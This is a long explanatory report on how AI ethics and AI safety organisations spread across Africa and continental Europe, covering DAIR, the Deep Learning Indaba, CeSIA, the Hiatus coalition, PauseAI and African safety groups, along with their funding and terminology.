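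DAIR's main African project is now the Huniki Federation, a group of language-technology organisations. Its members include Hadgu's company, Lesan, as well as Khaya AI and Ghana NLP, which work on Ghanaian languages. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* argues that a single giant model for everyone concentrates power, works badly for most of the world and draws investment away from small local firms. Members build their own models for particular tasks and stay independent, but can share data and look for customers together. DAIR plans to offer all the members' tools through one interface and run them on its own small data centre.

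According to the MacArthur Foundation, the idea grew out of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, when social media companies were poorly equipped to catch violent posts in Tigrinya. Lesan pays Tigrinya speakers for their knowledge of different dialects, which it couldn't get by copying text from the web. MacArthur also says Lesan translates Amharic and Tigrinya better than Google or Microsoft, but it gives no test scores and is one of DAIR's funders.

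MacArthur has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023. In July 2025, the Ford Foundation approved $1 million for Huniki until July 2028. Ford's *General Support* records another $1.25 million for DAIR's running costs up to September 2026. These awards total $4.5 million, less than a fifth of Open Philanthropy's $25.6 million for BlueDot.

In September 2026, DAIR's Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the "alternative Nobel", for challenging concentrated power in AI. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) lists her under "USA", while Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) calls her "an Ethiopian-born AI researcher". Both descriptions are accurate, and they show how hard it is to decide whether DAIR's work in Ethiopia counts as American influence abroad.

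### Is "export" the right word?

In Africa, local networks often came first and later supplied people to American-built ones, so "export" can be a misleading word for how these networks spread. DAIR gained experienced people from African networks that it had no part in creating. One was the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine-learning meeting founded by Africans, whose stated purpose is to strengthen African AI "for Africans, by Africans". Sefala won its best-poster prize in 2018, three years before DAIR existed. Moorosi was a founding member of the Indaba, and CDAC Network's *Nyalleng Moorosi* lists her earlier jobs at the South African research council and Google. Siminyu is an Indaba trustee.

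Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 988 people at the August 2025 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, and another 6,000 at smaller events in 47 countries. Masakhane, a community of researchers who build technology for African languages, began as an Indaba workshop, as did groups working on health, climate and computer vision. Locals also founded many digital-rights groups, such as Research ICT Africa in South Africa, Digital Futures Lab in India and La Quadrature du Net in France.

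"AI ethics network" would be an outsider's label for the Indaba. Its 2025 workshops covered responsible AI, data governance and inclusion, but also robotics, finance and quantum machine learning, and its tutorials taught language models and reinforcement learning. Many participants presumably came to learn machine learning, with neither the ethics nor the safety camp in mind. The Indaba acknowledges that until 2025 it hadn't systematically measured its long-term effect on careers and institutions, so attendance is better evidence of its reach than of its influence.

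Ideas have also spread from abroad to the United States. In June 2026 Gebru told Satyanarayana that DAIR had tried to adopt some practices of Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation she had praised in 2022.

The word "export" describes the funding better. Besides the American foundations, government aid agencies have paid for a good deal of this work. In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency SIDA started AI4D Africa, a programme to support research and policies for responsible AI. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, reviews the current phase, which also covers Asia. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* describes a further commitment by a group of funders, and earlier work by the German aid agency GIZ with Mozilla on voice data in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda.

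Masakhane now awards grants as well. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026) describes projects that include Tanzania's first substantial sign-language dataset and models that can tell Hausa dialects apart. Masakhane, an African organisation, chose the recipients, but not all of them are African. Microsoft's published project list includes World Food Program USA, for speech technology in seven languages, and a French organisation that is recording three languages of Cameroon.

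### Who speaks for the "Global South"?

In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) studied how foreign money and audiences affect the way people in AI ethics describe their own work. They looked for people who used terms from both AI ethics and global politics in their biographies, posts or publications. They contacted 60, interviewed 20 for 30 to 60 minutes each, and read what those 20 had published online. Fifteen of the interviewees had doctorates, and all spoke English.

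Interviewees saw four main problems with the term "Global South":

- It lumps together countries with very different power. A South African said that China and South Africa both use the label, but that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same".
- People use it to mean "behind" in AI and regulation, with European or American rules as the standard.
- It implies that people there don't understand technology. A Brazilian recalled that when police use of face recognition led to unlawful arrests in Copacabana, the media blamed Brazilian incompetence rather than the technology or the decision to use it.
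- It presents these countries as places to sell AI to, and overlooks the minerals, labour and knowledge that they supply.

Even so, 18 of the 20 interviewees had used the term "Global South" in their own public writing, and only two of those had openly criticized it. The sample favored people who use the term, because it was one of the phrases Radiya-Dixit and Christin searched for when deciding whom to contact. One interviewee, a Latin American researcher whom the study calls Gabriela, said that the term makes little sense when she gives a talk in Spanish, but that she uses it in papers because the researchers she wants to reach were trained in the North. She added that American researchers rarely have to mention that their own findings are about the United States.

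Funders exert similar pressure. A South African academic said that anyone who takes money from IDRC or another development agency has to include what the agency wants, and that there are no large local funders to balance it. Technology companies also influence what data researchers collect and how they license it. An Ethiopian interviewee described a group in Mali that was building machine translation from its own communities' data and was turned down for a grant meant for such groups. A researcher from London then got Gates Foundation money to collect the data. This is one person's account, but a count of grants "for Africa" would not show who received the money.

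Half of the 20 people Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed worked in the United States, Canada, Germany or Ireland. That reflects how the researchers found them, partly through papers at English-language conferences, but conference organisers and journalists are likely to find the same people. The Ethiopian interviewee, who works in Europe, had sat on a panel where the moderator kept asking him about AI policy in Africa, as if he could speak for all 54 countries. He wanted people to treat him as an expert in his own subject.

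A Black Brazilian pointed out that "Global South" can mean the white elites of São Paulo or Cape Town, and that people from India's lower castes may have more in common with Black Brazilians than those elites do. Mozilla's embedded fellowships partly address this objection because a local organisation defines the problem, but Mozilla still picks the organisations.

Replacing the term "Global South" won't do much by itself. Mozilla prefers "Global Majority", but a South African interviewee in a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation said that this term comes mostly from scholars who have moved to the North and that few people in her own research circles use it. The policy brief *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) recommends naming the country or community concerned and funding research led by local universities and community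 groups.

Some American critics of the industry had already recognized that their vocabulary might not apply abroad. *A New AI Lexicon*, from the New York research institute AI Now, warned against assuming that "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability" mean the same things, or even matter, in debates in the global South. Colonial-era law and dependence on foreign companies shape how governments there handle data, which can leave terms such as transparency with little practical meaning.

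### Little sign of the quarrel with AI safety

Gebru, the founder of DAIR, remains hostile to the safety camp's central concern. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview from October, she called claims of existential risk overblown. She described the real problem as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

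There is little evidence that these networks passed her view on to their partners abroad. When DAIR describes Huniki, it criticises large technology companies and their giant models but doesn't mention AI safety. Mozilla neither endorses nor attacks work on existential risk in its calls for fellows. The Indaba discusses responsible AI in its impact report without contrasting it with other approaches.

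Interviews are a better test than official documents like these. At the 2026 AI summit in India, the AI Now Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, helped a podcast record twelve interviews about terms it described as co-opted by global summits. The episode *Lingo Bingo at the India AI Summit* covered "data rich", "sovereignty", "human capital" and "linguistic diversity". None of these terms comes from the AI safety community. Chenai Chair, who directs Masakhane's African Languages Hub, discussed linguistic diversity.

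Even distrust of the technology industry has spread unevenly. Data Science Africa runs workshops and summer schools across the continent, and one of its co-founders, Ciira wa Maina, sits on DAIR's advisory committee. Data Science Africa's *DSA Activity Report 2025* thanks Google, Google DeepMind and Meta for their sustained investment. Gebru, by contrast, wants research to stop depending on corporate money.

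The 20 interviews offer another small test, because participants could speak anonymously and many were blunt. None of those quoted brings up AI safety or existential risk, though Radiya-Dixit and Christin didn't ask about either. Several attacked American power, and some of that anger was directed at the AI ethics camp itself. A researcher in India, called Aditi in the study, once adjusted her language to suit American conferences but now refuses. "I don't want to be in your conference", she said. "We have our conferences." She was also angry that most of the American AI ethics community had said nothing about Gaza, and had concluded that "American research is not emancipatory for me".

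## Did the rivalry take hold in continental Europe?

The rivalry mostly did not take hold in France, where both kinds of group are well organised. Both were active in Paris in February 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted an international summit on AI, but they seem to have barely engaged with each other. A researcher at a leading French think tank has repeated the argument that talk of distant risks distracts regulators, but directed it at Silicon Valley rather than at French people who work on AI safety. The French groups differ more obviously over whether to help governments regulate AI or to resist its spread altogether.

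### From EffiSciences to a national centre

EffiSciences, the collective behind the ML4Good bootcamps, began in January 2022. It worked on AI safety alongside biological risks and climate change, and by mid-2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers. Its teaching came largely from abroad. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet explained in *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* that the bootcamp condensed parts of a longer programme in Berkeley and of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language reading course. They turned the same reading course into the Turing Seminar, ten two-hour sessions that counted towards degrees at some of France's most selective institutions. The students of impactRIO in Brazil had no comparable place in the university curriculum.

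EffiSciences kept a tally of what became of its students:

| Programme | Students | Result, by EffiSciences' count |
|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 "highly involved" in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar, taught three times | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two educational hackathons | About 150 | 3 "highly involved" |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact |

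EffiSciences' bootcamps look far more effective than its other activities, but they also took the keenest people. It recommended its one-day training courses partly as a way to select people for the bootcamps. Across all its activities, EffiSciences counted 43 highly engaged people, equivalent to 23 full-time workers. The count included people writing blog posts or still studying, and EffiSciences had to guess how many would have become involved anyway. It was also raising money when it published the figures.

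Dana and colleagues acknowledged that the Turing Seminar had drawn few students into AI safety. Many of the best students were looking for internships in France and couldn't find any in the field. Dana and colleagues valued the course mainly because it gave the subject some standing with the universities.

AI ethics already had that standing. Dana and colleagues wrote that professors in France could easily teach it and get support for research, and they hoped the more scientific parts of AI safety could win similar approval. They described the two fields as overlapping and complementary, and called for unified research. This was nearly the opposite of the quarrel then going on in English. They did hope that academics who learned about AI safety would adapt their own research towards it, but they did not suggest that safety researchers should take up discrimination or working conditions. EffiSciences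 had adopted the safety camp's label and agenda, but it treated AI ethics as an established related field whose standing it hoped to share.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) grew out of this work in March 2024. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had been head of AI at EffiSciences, according to his own biography. An EffiSciences co-founder, Siméon Campos, became an adviser, and for a time donors could give to CeSIA through EffiSciences' donation page, according to a message on the funding platform Manifund. In its launch announcement, CeSIA described the ML4Good bootcamps, which started two years before the centre, as the beginning of its own work.

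CeSIA explained its name in a footnote, saying that *sécurité* is the usual French for "safety" and *sûreté* for "security". Ordinary usage is less consistent, as it is in Spanish and Portuguese. France's national cybersecurity agency, for example, uses *sécurité* for "security" in its name.

EffiSciences had mostly taught students, whereas CeSIA also set out to influence the state. It advised the government on a national body to evaluate AI systems and took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the videos had more than three million views in a month. CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, and on Manifund the safety researcher Neel Nanda asked why such a small, new organisation was trying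 to do advocacy, research and field-building at once.

The centre also changed how it made its case. Its staff prefer to illustrate the risks of AI with failures that researchers have already demonstrated. They generally avoid theory such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Their worries were still recognisably those of the safety camp, including the fear that France's enthusiasm for open-source AI would make powerful systems easier to misuse and harder to control.

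CeSIA's partners and funders were more mixed. Its round tables included the French data protection regulator, the AI company Mistral AI and Mozilla, a funder of the ethics camp. Attending a round table is a small commitment, but it suggests that these organisations did not see CeSIA as a sworn opponent. CeSIA's funders included established backers of AI safety, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but also a German donation platform and a Swedish foundation. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps.

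By 2026 CeSIA had seven people. According to Segerie (2026), its director had started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI that 12 Nobel laureates endorsed.

CeSIA also commissioned a poll from the firm OpinionWay that spring. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. When asked what should come first in AI, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% chose performance and innovation.

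That question combined both camps' concerns in a single answer, so the poll cannot show which camp the French public prefers. It is better evidence about CeSIA, which apparently saw no need to make people choose. In another question, nearly eight in ten respondents supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. This also combined the two camps' concerns, because safety researchers tend to worry about capabilities and rights groups about uses.

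CeSIA also objected to the EU's plan to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems by almost two years. These rules mostly cover systems already in use in areas such as hiring, education and policing, where the ethics camp has done much of its work. CeSIA is best described as a case of adaptation. It has kept the safety label and the fear of catastrophe, but in public it also addresses rights and present harms, without presenting them as a rival cause. Its technical research has changed less. Its main project at launch tested the safeguards around language models, which would have fit the research agenda of any safety group in London or Berkeley.

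### The Hiatus coalition

On 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, more than twenty French organisations announced a coalition called Hiatus. Their joint article in Le Monde, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), urged people, in the name of human, social and environmental rights, to resist the mass deployment of AI.

The founding manifesto of the Hiatus coalition, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, lists 22 first signatories. They include the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group that dates from the Dreyfus affair. Unions of judges, lawyers and teachers also signed, as did Attac, which campaigns against financial globalisation, and L'Atelier Paysan, a cooperative that helps farmers build their own machinery. Few of these organisations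 were founded because of AI, and none needed a foreign fellowship to start.

The signatories say that AI depends on data, capital and natural resources accumulated by multinational companies and the military, and that more chips and data centres mean more mining and more use of water and energy. They say AI intensifies the exploitation of the people who build and maintain it, particularly in the Global South, and takes skill and control away from workers in fields from farming to the arts. They also blame it for worsening discrimination by gender, class and race, and for helping governments to cut public services. They accept that some applications might serve the public, but they demand "democratic control over this technology and a drastic limitation of its uses".

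An American reader would recognise most of this as Critical AI, and some of the vocabulary may well have come from there. The signatories, however, place it in an older dispute about computers, presenting current promises about AI as a continuation of more than half a century of rhetoric about computerisation.

They never mention extinction, effective altruism or the AI safety camp. The closest they come is criticizing the idea that AI is bound to bring progress as long as society takes "certain risks" into account. That passage is about industry and government, though a safety institute could be said to hold the same view. La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* names the same targets in its introduction: public policy that serves the technology industry, and AI's human and environmental costs.

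Hiatus and CeSIA disagree most clearly about the AI Act. Hiatus dismisses the Act as an attempt to promote a booming market, passed off as effective regulation. CeSIA helped draft the code that puts part of the Act into practice and complains that the rest is late. This disagreement does not depend on whether present harms or future catastrophes matter more, since someone concerned only about racist policing software could still side with CeSIA and want the Act enforced.

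The responses to Hiatus were not about existential risk either. In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, the internet engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025) agreed with the signatories on most things but thought their criticism was misdirected because it gave AI too large a role. He was also critical of the summit's boosters, so this was a dispute among critics of the technology industry over how much to blame on AI itself. In heise online's *France*, a German news report on the launch, the opposing view came from Bitkom, a digital industry association that wanted Germany to enable more AI innovation.

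Hiatus uses the word "resistance" for its opposition to the deployment of AI, not to the AI safety camp. It does not call itself an AI ethics group. Its agenda overlaps with that of Critical AI, but much of it comes from French unions, rights groups and environmentalists who had their own reasons for it.

### Two campaigns in the same week

While Hiatus was preparing its launch, the campaign group Pause IA was planning a public forum in Paris for 8 or 9 February. It is the French branch of PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of more powerful general-purpose AI. Pause IA's *Presentation Document* invited civil society organisations to speak, run stalls and help design the programme. The group hoped for more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organisations, and described its aim as a broad coalition around realistic solutions.

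Pause IA, CeSIA and EffiSciences are not among the first 22 signatories of Hiatus, though some of them could have joined later. No record of a direct exchange between Hiatus and Pause IA, friendly or hostile, has come to light, though activists who were in Paris that week could have argued in person.

One reason for the silence may be that the two groups want to restrict different things. The treaty that Pause IA wants would stop companies from training more powerful systems, but it would not affect existing face-recognition cameras or programs that score welfare claimants. Hiatus wants much less AI in offices, homes and public services, which would not by itself prevent a company in California from training a more capable model. A person could support both demands, but they do not bring the two groups to the same meetings or give them much to argue about.

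The distraction argument had already reached France by then. *Les risques de l'IA* (Pajot, 2024), a study for the foreign policy institute Ifri, describes drawing regulators' attention towards long-term risks as one of the strategies at work in debates about AI. Benjamin Pajot had previously worked on digital issues for the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff.

Pajot's version of the rivalry, unlike the usual one in English, was a contest between enthusiasts and alarmists. Pajot traced both groups to Silicon Valley and argued that their positions sometimes converge, because many prominent figures in the industry share the goal of building artificial general intelligence and want above all to keep expanding their business. Pajot took some of the newer dangers seriously, including those in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but thought the media paid too little attention to ecological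 damage and inequality. On this account, the quarrel over doomsday is largely American. A French reader could share Pajot's suspicion of Sam Altman and Elon Musk without having any opinion of a small centre in Paris that teaches students about AI safety.

France as a whole is therefore a case of coexistence, with separate programmes, members and demands on each side.

### PauseAI, from the Netherlands outwards

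PauseAI is an AI safety network that spread from continental Europe rather than from Britain or America. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in 2023 and built it up through a server on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers who met there started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. PauseAI Global, the central body, reported in about June 2026 that the network had reached more than 15 countries.

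Its current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly to build the French chapter, which now has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. The chapter also turned its campaign around the G7 summit into a kit for other chapters. PauseAI UK relied for its activism in London on money from the central body, which has a Dutch founder and a French head, and warned that this support would last only until the middle of 2026.

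PauseAI's ideas and community are more Anglophone than its leaders. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had made the idea of a pause famous in March 2023. PauseAI published its 2026 funding appeal in English on the EA Forum, and its German organisers find some of their local leaders through effective altruist and AI safety groups.

PauseAI lets its chapters choose their own tactics but gives them little say over the agenda. Each chapter has to adopt a charter, a mission statement, a set of public positions and a code of conduct. It may add to these but not contradict them. The central body can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name, and important press requests go to its communications director. The leaders want these rules to keep the movement from drifting as it grows. A chapter that decided to campaign mainly against police use of AI would probably have to do so under another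 name. The rules thus discourage the kind of adaptation that CeSIA, as an independent organisation, could make.

PauseAI says it did all this on less than $600,000 over three years. That averages less than $200,000 a year, the cost of two of Mozilla's embedded fellowships. The figure understates the effort, because several people worked full-time without pay. In June 2026 the organisation had enough money to last until October and said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. It is unclear whether it raised the money. The funding appeal drew criticism on the EA Forum, where one reader objected that nobody could judge PauseAI without a proper account of its history with PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders. This dispute was within the safety camp and did not involve the ethics camp.

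The federation's first coordinated campaign concerned the AI summit in India in February 2026. Twelve national groups took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. PauseAI treated the campaign mainly as a test of its own organisation, and does not report that any government changed its position as a result.

That same month PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech, the panellists came from four political families, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice so that it could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability, and PauseAI credits the conference with prompting this. Another member, Saskia Bricmont, told the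 organisers that she agreed with them but needed to see more public support. PauseAI has since built much of its case for funding on that remark, arguing that experts can persuade politicians in private but that politicians will not act until voters show they care.

In Germany, the network tries to produce such voters by setting up local groups. When someone in a new city is willing to lead one, a full-time volunteer travels there, helps with flyers and online publicity, and plans the first event with local people. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national organisers track its progress with performance indicators. They also try to make sure it can survive its founder's departure, which has caused other local groups to fold. At the national level, the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag on existential risk and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement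 asking the government to support red lines for AI.

The German chapter has adopted the safety camp's label and agenda. There is no sign that it has adopted the rivalry, but the evidence is thinner than in France. PauseAI does not mention German AI ethics groups when it describes the chapter's work, and an organisation asking for money has good reason to leave out its quarrels.

PauseAI has been willing to work with people who care mainly about present harms. In February 2026 it organised a march of about 300 people in London with groups focused on those harms, and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. PauseAI says that people who came because of current harms ended the day in favour of a pause. Its next campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", began with unemployment. In France the campaign led to demonstrations in three cities, more than seventy personal testimonies and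 an article in the weekly Le Nouvel Obs. Six partner organisations, which PauseAI doesn't name, took part. If one of them was a union in Hiatus, the two French networks have been closer than their public statements suggest.

PauseAI calls jobs an accessible way into a deeper conversation about catastrophe, and a trade unionist might reasonably resent being treated as an entry point. PauseAI also keeps its distance from general hostility to AI. It lists being taken for Luddites among the main dangers to the movement, and it is wary of what it sees as an inflammatory and sometimes violent mood among opponents of AI. Hiatus has published nothing violent, but it calls on people to "resist AI and its world", which PauseAI's leaders might well consider too close to the politics they want to avoid.

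## Did African researchers take up the two camps?

The two camps interact far more in Africa than in France. Since about 2022, AI safety groups have started in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Zambia, most with ties to effective altruism or to training programmes abroad. Meanwhile, established institutes that work on inequality and human rights have begun applying the word "safety" to much of what they already studied. People from the two sides write papers together and sit on the same panels. They disagree, sometimes sharply, but mostly about what "safety" should cover.

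### ILINA in Kenya

When the ILINA Program in Kenya published its 2024 call for applicants, it had run a seminar and a research fellowship for two years. At the time, the program covered the broader concerns of effective altruism, namely AI, pandemics and animal welfare. The seminar lasted twelve weeks, and students could attend in Nairobi or online from elsewhere in Africa. Recent graduates could apply for the fellowship, which combined the seminar with three months of mentored project work for at least 20 hours a week. Each fellow received $3,500.

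By 2026 the description no longer mentioned animal welfare. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board, describes a mostly online fellowship with governance and technical tracks and a $5,000 scholarship. ILINA has also asked donors on Manifund for enough money to pay each fellow $12,000, which it said would be in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI.

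ILINA says its alumni have gone on to the research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in England, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme for African animal advocates. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former fellow, went to Harvard Law School and became a policy fellow with the university's AI safety student group. Sumaya Nur Adan, who worked with ILINA in 2023, was at an AI governance centre in Oxford two years later. These examples suggest that fellows often go abroad next, as in Rio, but they don't show what most fellows did.

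ILINA's early research took the safety camp's priorities as given. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, asked readers to assume that very capable AI could cause a global catastrophe, then argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether it happens. Such a country might host the data centres where a company trains a dangerous system. Its workers might supply the human feedback that shapes a model's behaviour, and its engineers might turn an openly released model into a riskier one. Its diplomats could help to secure or undermine an international agreement, as they had with climate change and drug patents.

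Abungu, Malonza and Adan acknowledged that AI would harm people in these countries in other ways, but put those harms outside the paper's scope. They also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, then hiring for AI policy, preferred specialists in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. They criticized the safety camp's geography but did not challenge its agenda.

A year later, ILINA's researchers were arguing from local conditions. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) described six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation on a new scale, the further subordination of local cultures, and a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The economic argument is that many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, but if AI can do call-centre or computing work for less, companies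 in rich countries have a reason to bring that work home and automate it. The poorer countries would then lose export income, while most of the profit from AI would go to the countries that build it.

An ethics researcher could make the same argument about today's chatbots. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues differ mainly in emphasis. They expect future systems to cause much worse harms and think a general concern about AI won't be enough.

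ILINA's lists of research topics changed in the same direction, but later. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited projects on how to get governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risk, which is a direct attempt to spread the safety agenda. For the following round, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* calls for tests of whether people can misuse AI for surveillance and censorship, and for evidence about its effects in African countries. It also calls for research into which dangers are specific to the Global South, particularly those that would not occur without the most advanced models. A simple credit-scoring program that shuts street traders out of borrowing would probably not qualify. ILINA has added local harms to the agenda but largely kept the safety camp's view of which systems matter most.

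### A research hub in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa also has roots in effective altruism. *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*, a web page by the University of Cape Town student society Effective Altruism UCT, mentions its strategic director, Benjamin Sturgeon. He was then studying AI safety on a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund. One of AI Safety South Africa's staff also directs Effective Altruism South Africa. In his funding-platform profile, *Leo Hyams*, Leo Hyams describes the organisation he founded as "focused on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI".

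It has taught two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. On Manifund, it reported $117,000 in funding from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the British AI Security Institute, and said Hyams had helped at least ten people make major career decisions in favour of AI safety.

Its largest project so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran for three months in early 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with one another and with people when their interests partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the fellowship and provided research direction. PIBBSS, a foreign organisation that runs similar fellowships, provided a model, and UCT's AI Initiative provided a university base.

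More than 1,000 people applied. The organisers budgeted about $20,500 per fellow, with nearly half going to the stipend and a tenth to accommodation. That is about eight times what Condor Camp spent per participant in South Africa, though Condor's programme lasted only a week. The organisers had money for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15, because they thought a small group would create too few lasting contacts. They eventually took ten.

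The Cooperative AI Foundation lists eight countries the fellows came from, and only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. This was partly by design, because the organisers wanted to bring Africans into AI safety research but also to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States for foreigners who have trouble getting British or American visas.

The programme brought an international research agenda to Cape Town largely unchanged. None of the best-documented projects is particularly African, and all of them would fit a fellowship in London. Two fellows built a tool to check whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate. Another designed a test of whether agents know when to share private information, and a fourth studied whether models cooperate more with models they consider similar to themselves.

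AI Safety South Africa's other activities are more varied. In March 2026 it held a workshop with Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab, where one researcher explained how studying a model's internal workings might help adapt it to African conditions. Two others proposed splitting the part of a system that judges its answers into separate moral components, so that an auditor could see which values it applies. This comes close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, because it lets people question whose values a technical method serves.

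The group also reads people who doubt the premises of AI safety. At one session of AI Safety South Africa's *Reading Group & Discussion*, members spent 40 minutes silently reading a paper that treats AI as a continuation of older computing and many worries about it as old internet problems. The notice for another session calls AI's effects on the Global South "a common concern" in the community. Members may have rejected everything they read, but the organisers were evidently willing to show it to newcomers.

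### Newer groups in Nigeria and Zambia

AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, describes its purpose as building a "pipeline into global AI safety". Its main programme is a free four-week online course, with individual coaching for people who want to apply for fellowships abroad. The organisation hopes to partner with programmes such as ML4Good and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and to start clubs at four to six Nigerian universities in its first year. Its website describes plans more than results, and it was still looking for money to pay for its first year.

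Its reasons are mostly those an ethics group would give. Foreign AI systems already help decide who gets a loan or a job interview in Nigeria, often without data that represent Nigerians. Social media filters misread local languages, and medical tools rely on data from patients on other continents. The founders also complain that African experience barely features in the evidence behind global AI policy.

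Many of the fellowships that the hub recommends focus on the most advanced models rather than these harms. The founders may regard both as part of one field. They may also have found that examples about loans and hospitals persuade Nigerian students more readily than warnings about runaway machines, just as organisers in Brazil found arguments about future generations less persuasive.

AI Safety Zambia (2026) held its first meetup in Lusaka on 28 June 2026, using a format from DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online. One co-founder explained how neural networks learn and why chatbots make things up. The other, who had taken part in OpenAI's network of outside testers, told the audience that AI safety includes ethics, public policy and public participation as well as technical research. This co-founder said they started the group because much of Africa has too few opportunities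 to learn about AI safety, and stressed that systems built elsewhere will increasingly shape African schools, hospitals and governments, so Africans need enough expertise to have a say in how that happens.

A teacher in the audience worried that students would stop thinking for themselves, and a writer there wanted safety to cover culture, fairness and representation. In their account of the evening, the organisers mention alignment but not catastrophe or extinction, even though they posted it on the EA Forum, where those subjects would have been welcome. The group began with the safety label and a much broader agenda than the safety camp's, though one evening is little evidence of what it will become.

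### What established institutes mean by safety

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, belongs to the ethics camp by the usual signs, but it has also come to use the word "safety". Its *Annual Report 2024* gives its mission as reducing "global inequalities exacerbated by AI". The Center's main project is an African observatory on responsible AI, and it has helped to put UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into practice.

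Its researchers led *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 25 authors from universities, institutes and the Canadian funder IDRC. The paper defines AI safety as dealing with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of the most advanced models, and adds that safety "cannot be separated" from broader ethical considerations.

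They take their three classes of risk from the International AI Safety Report and fill them with African cases:

| Risk | Meaning | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm | Face-recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda; voice cloning by fraudsters in Ghana |
| Malfunction | The system fails | Medical tools trained on unsuitable data; moderation software that missed hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war |
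| Systemic risk | Wide use of AI damages society | Lost outsourcing jobs; water use by data centres; electronic waste dumped in Accra |

The safety camp's central fear, that an AI system will escape everyone's control, hardly comes up in this scheme. That is what "loss of control" usually means in AI safety, but under the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control" the paper mainly discusses drones that kill civilians, mercenaries who use AI without oversight and armed groups that might seize military technology. In each of these cases, people lose control to other people rather than to an AI system.

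Segun and colleagues found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The figure comes from the Global Center's own index, which counts activity by private groups as well as governments. It is a reasonable sign that the subject was new, but data collection ended in November 2023, so it misses most of what has happened since.

The paper proposes that governments base AI policy on human rights and set up an African AI safety institute. It also calls for public education, an annual African Union forum, and an early-warning system for fakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. The institute would test African models and study local risks. It would need much more computing power to examine foreign models, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

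A new institution soon took up part of this plan. The Global Center and UCT launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety much more narrowly than the hub's founders had in the definition they had just published. It emphasises technical ways to make systems reliable, and treats defence against deliberate attacks as a separate subject, AI security.

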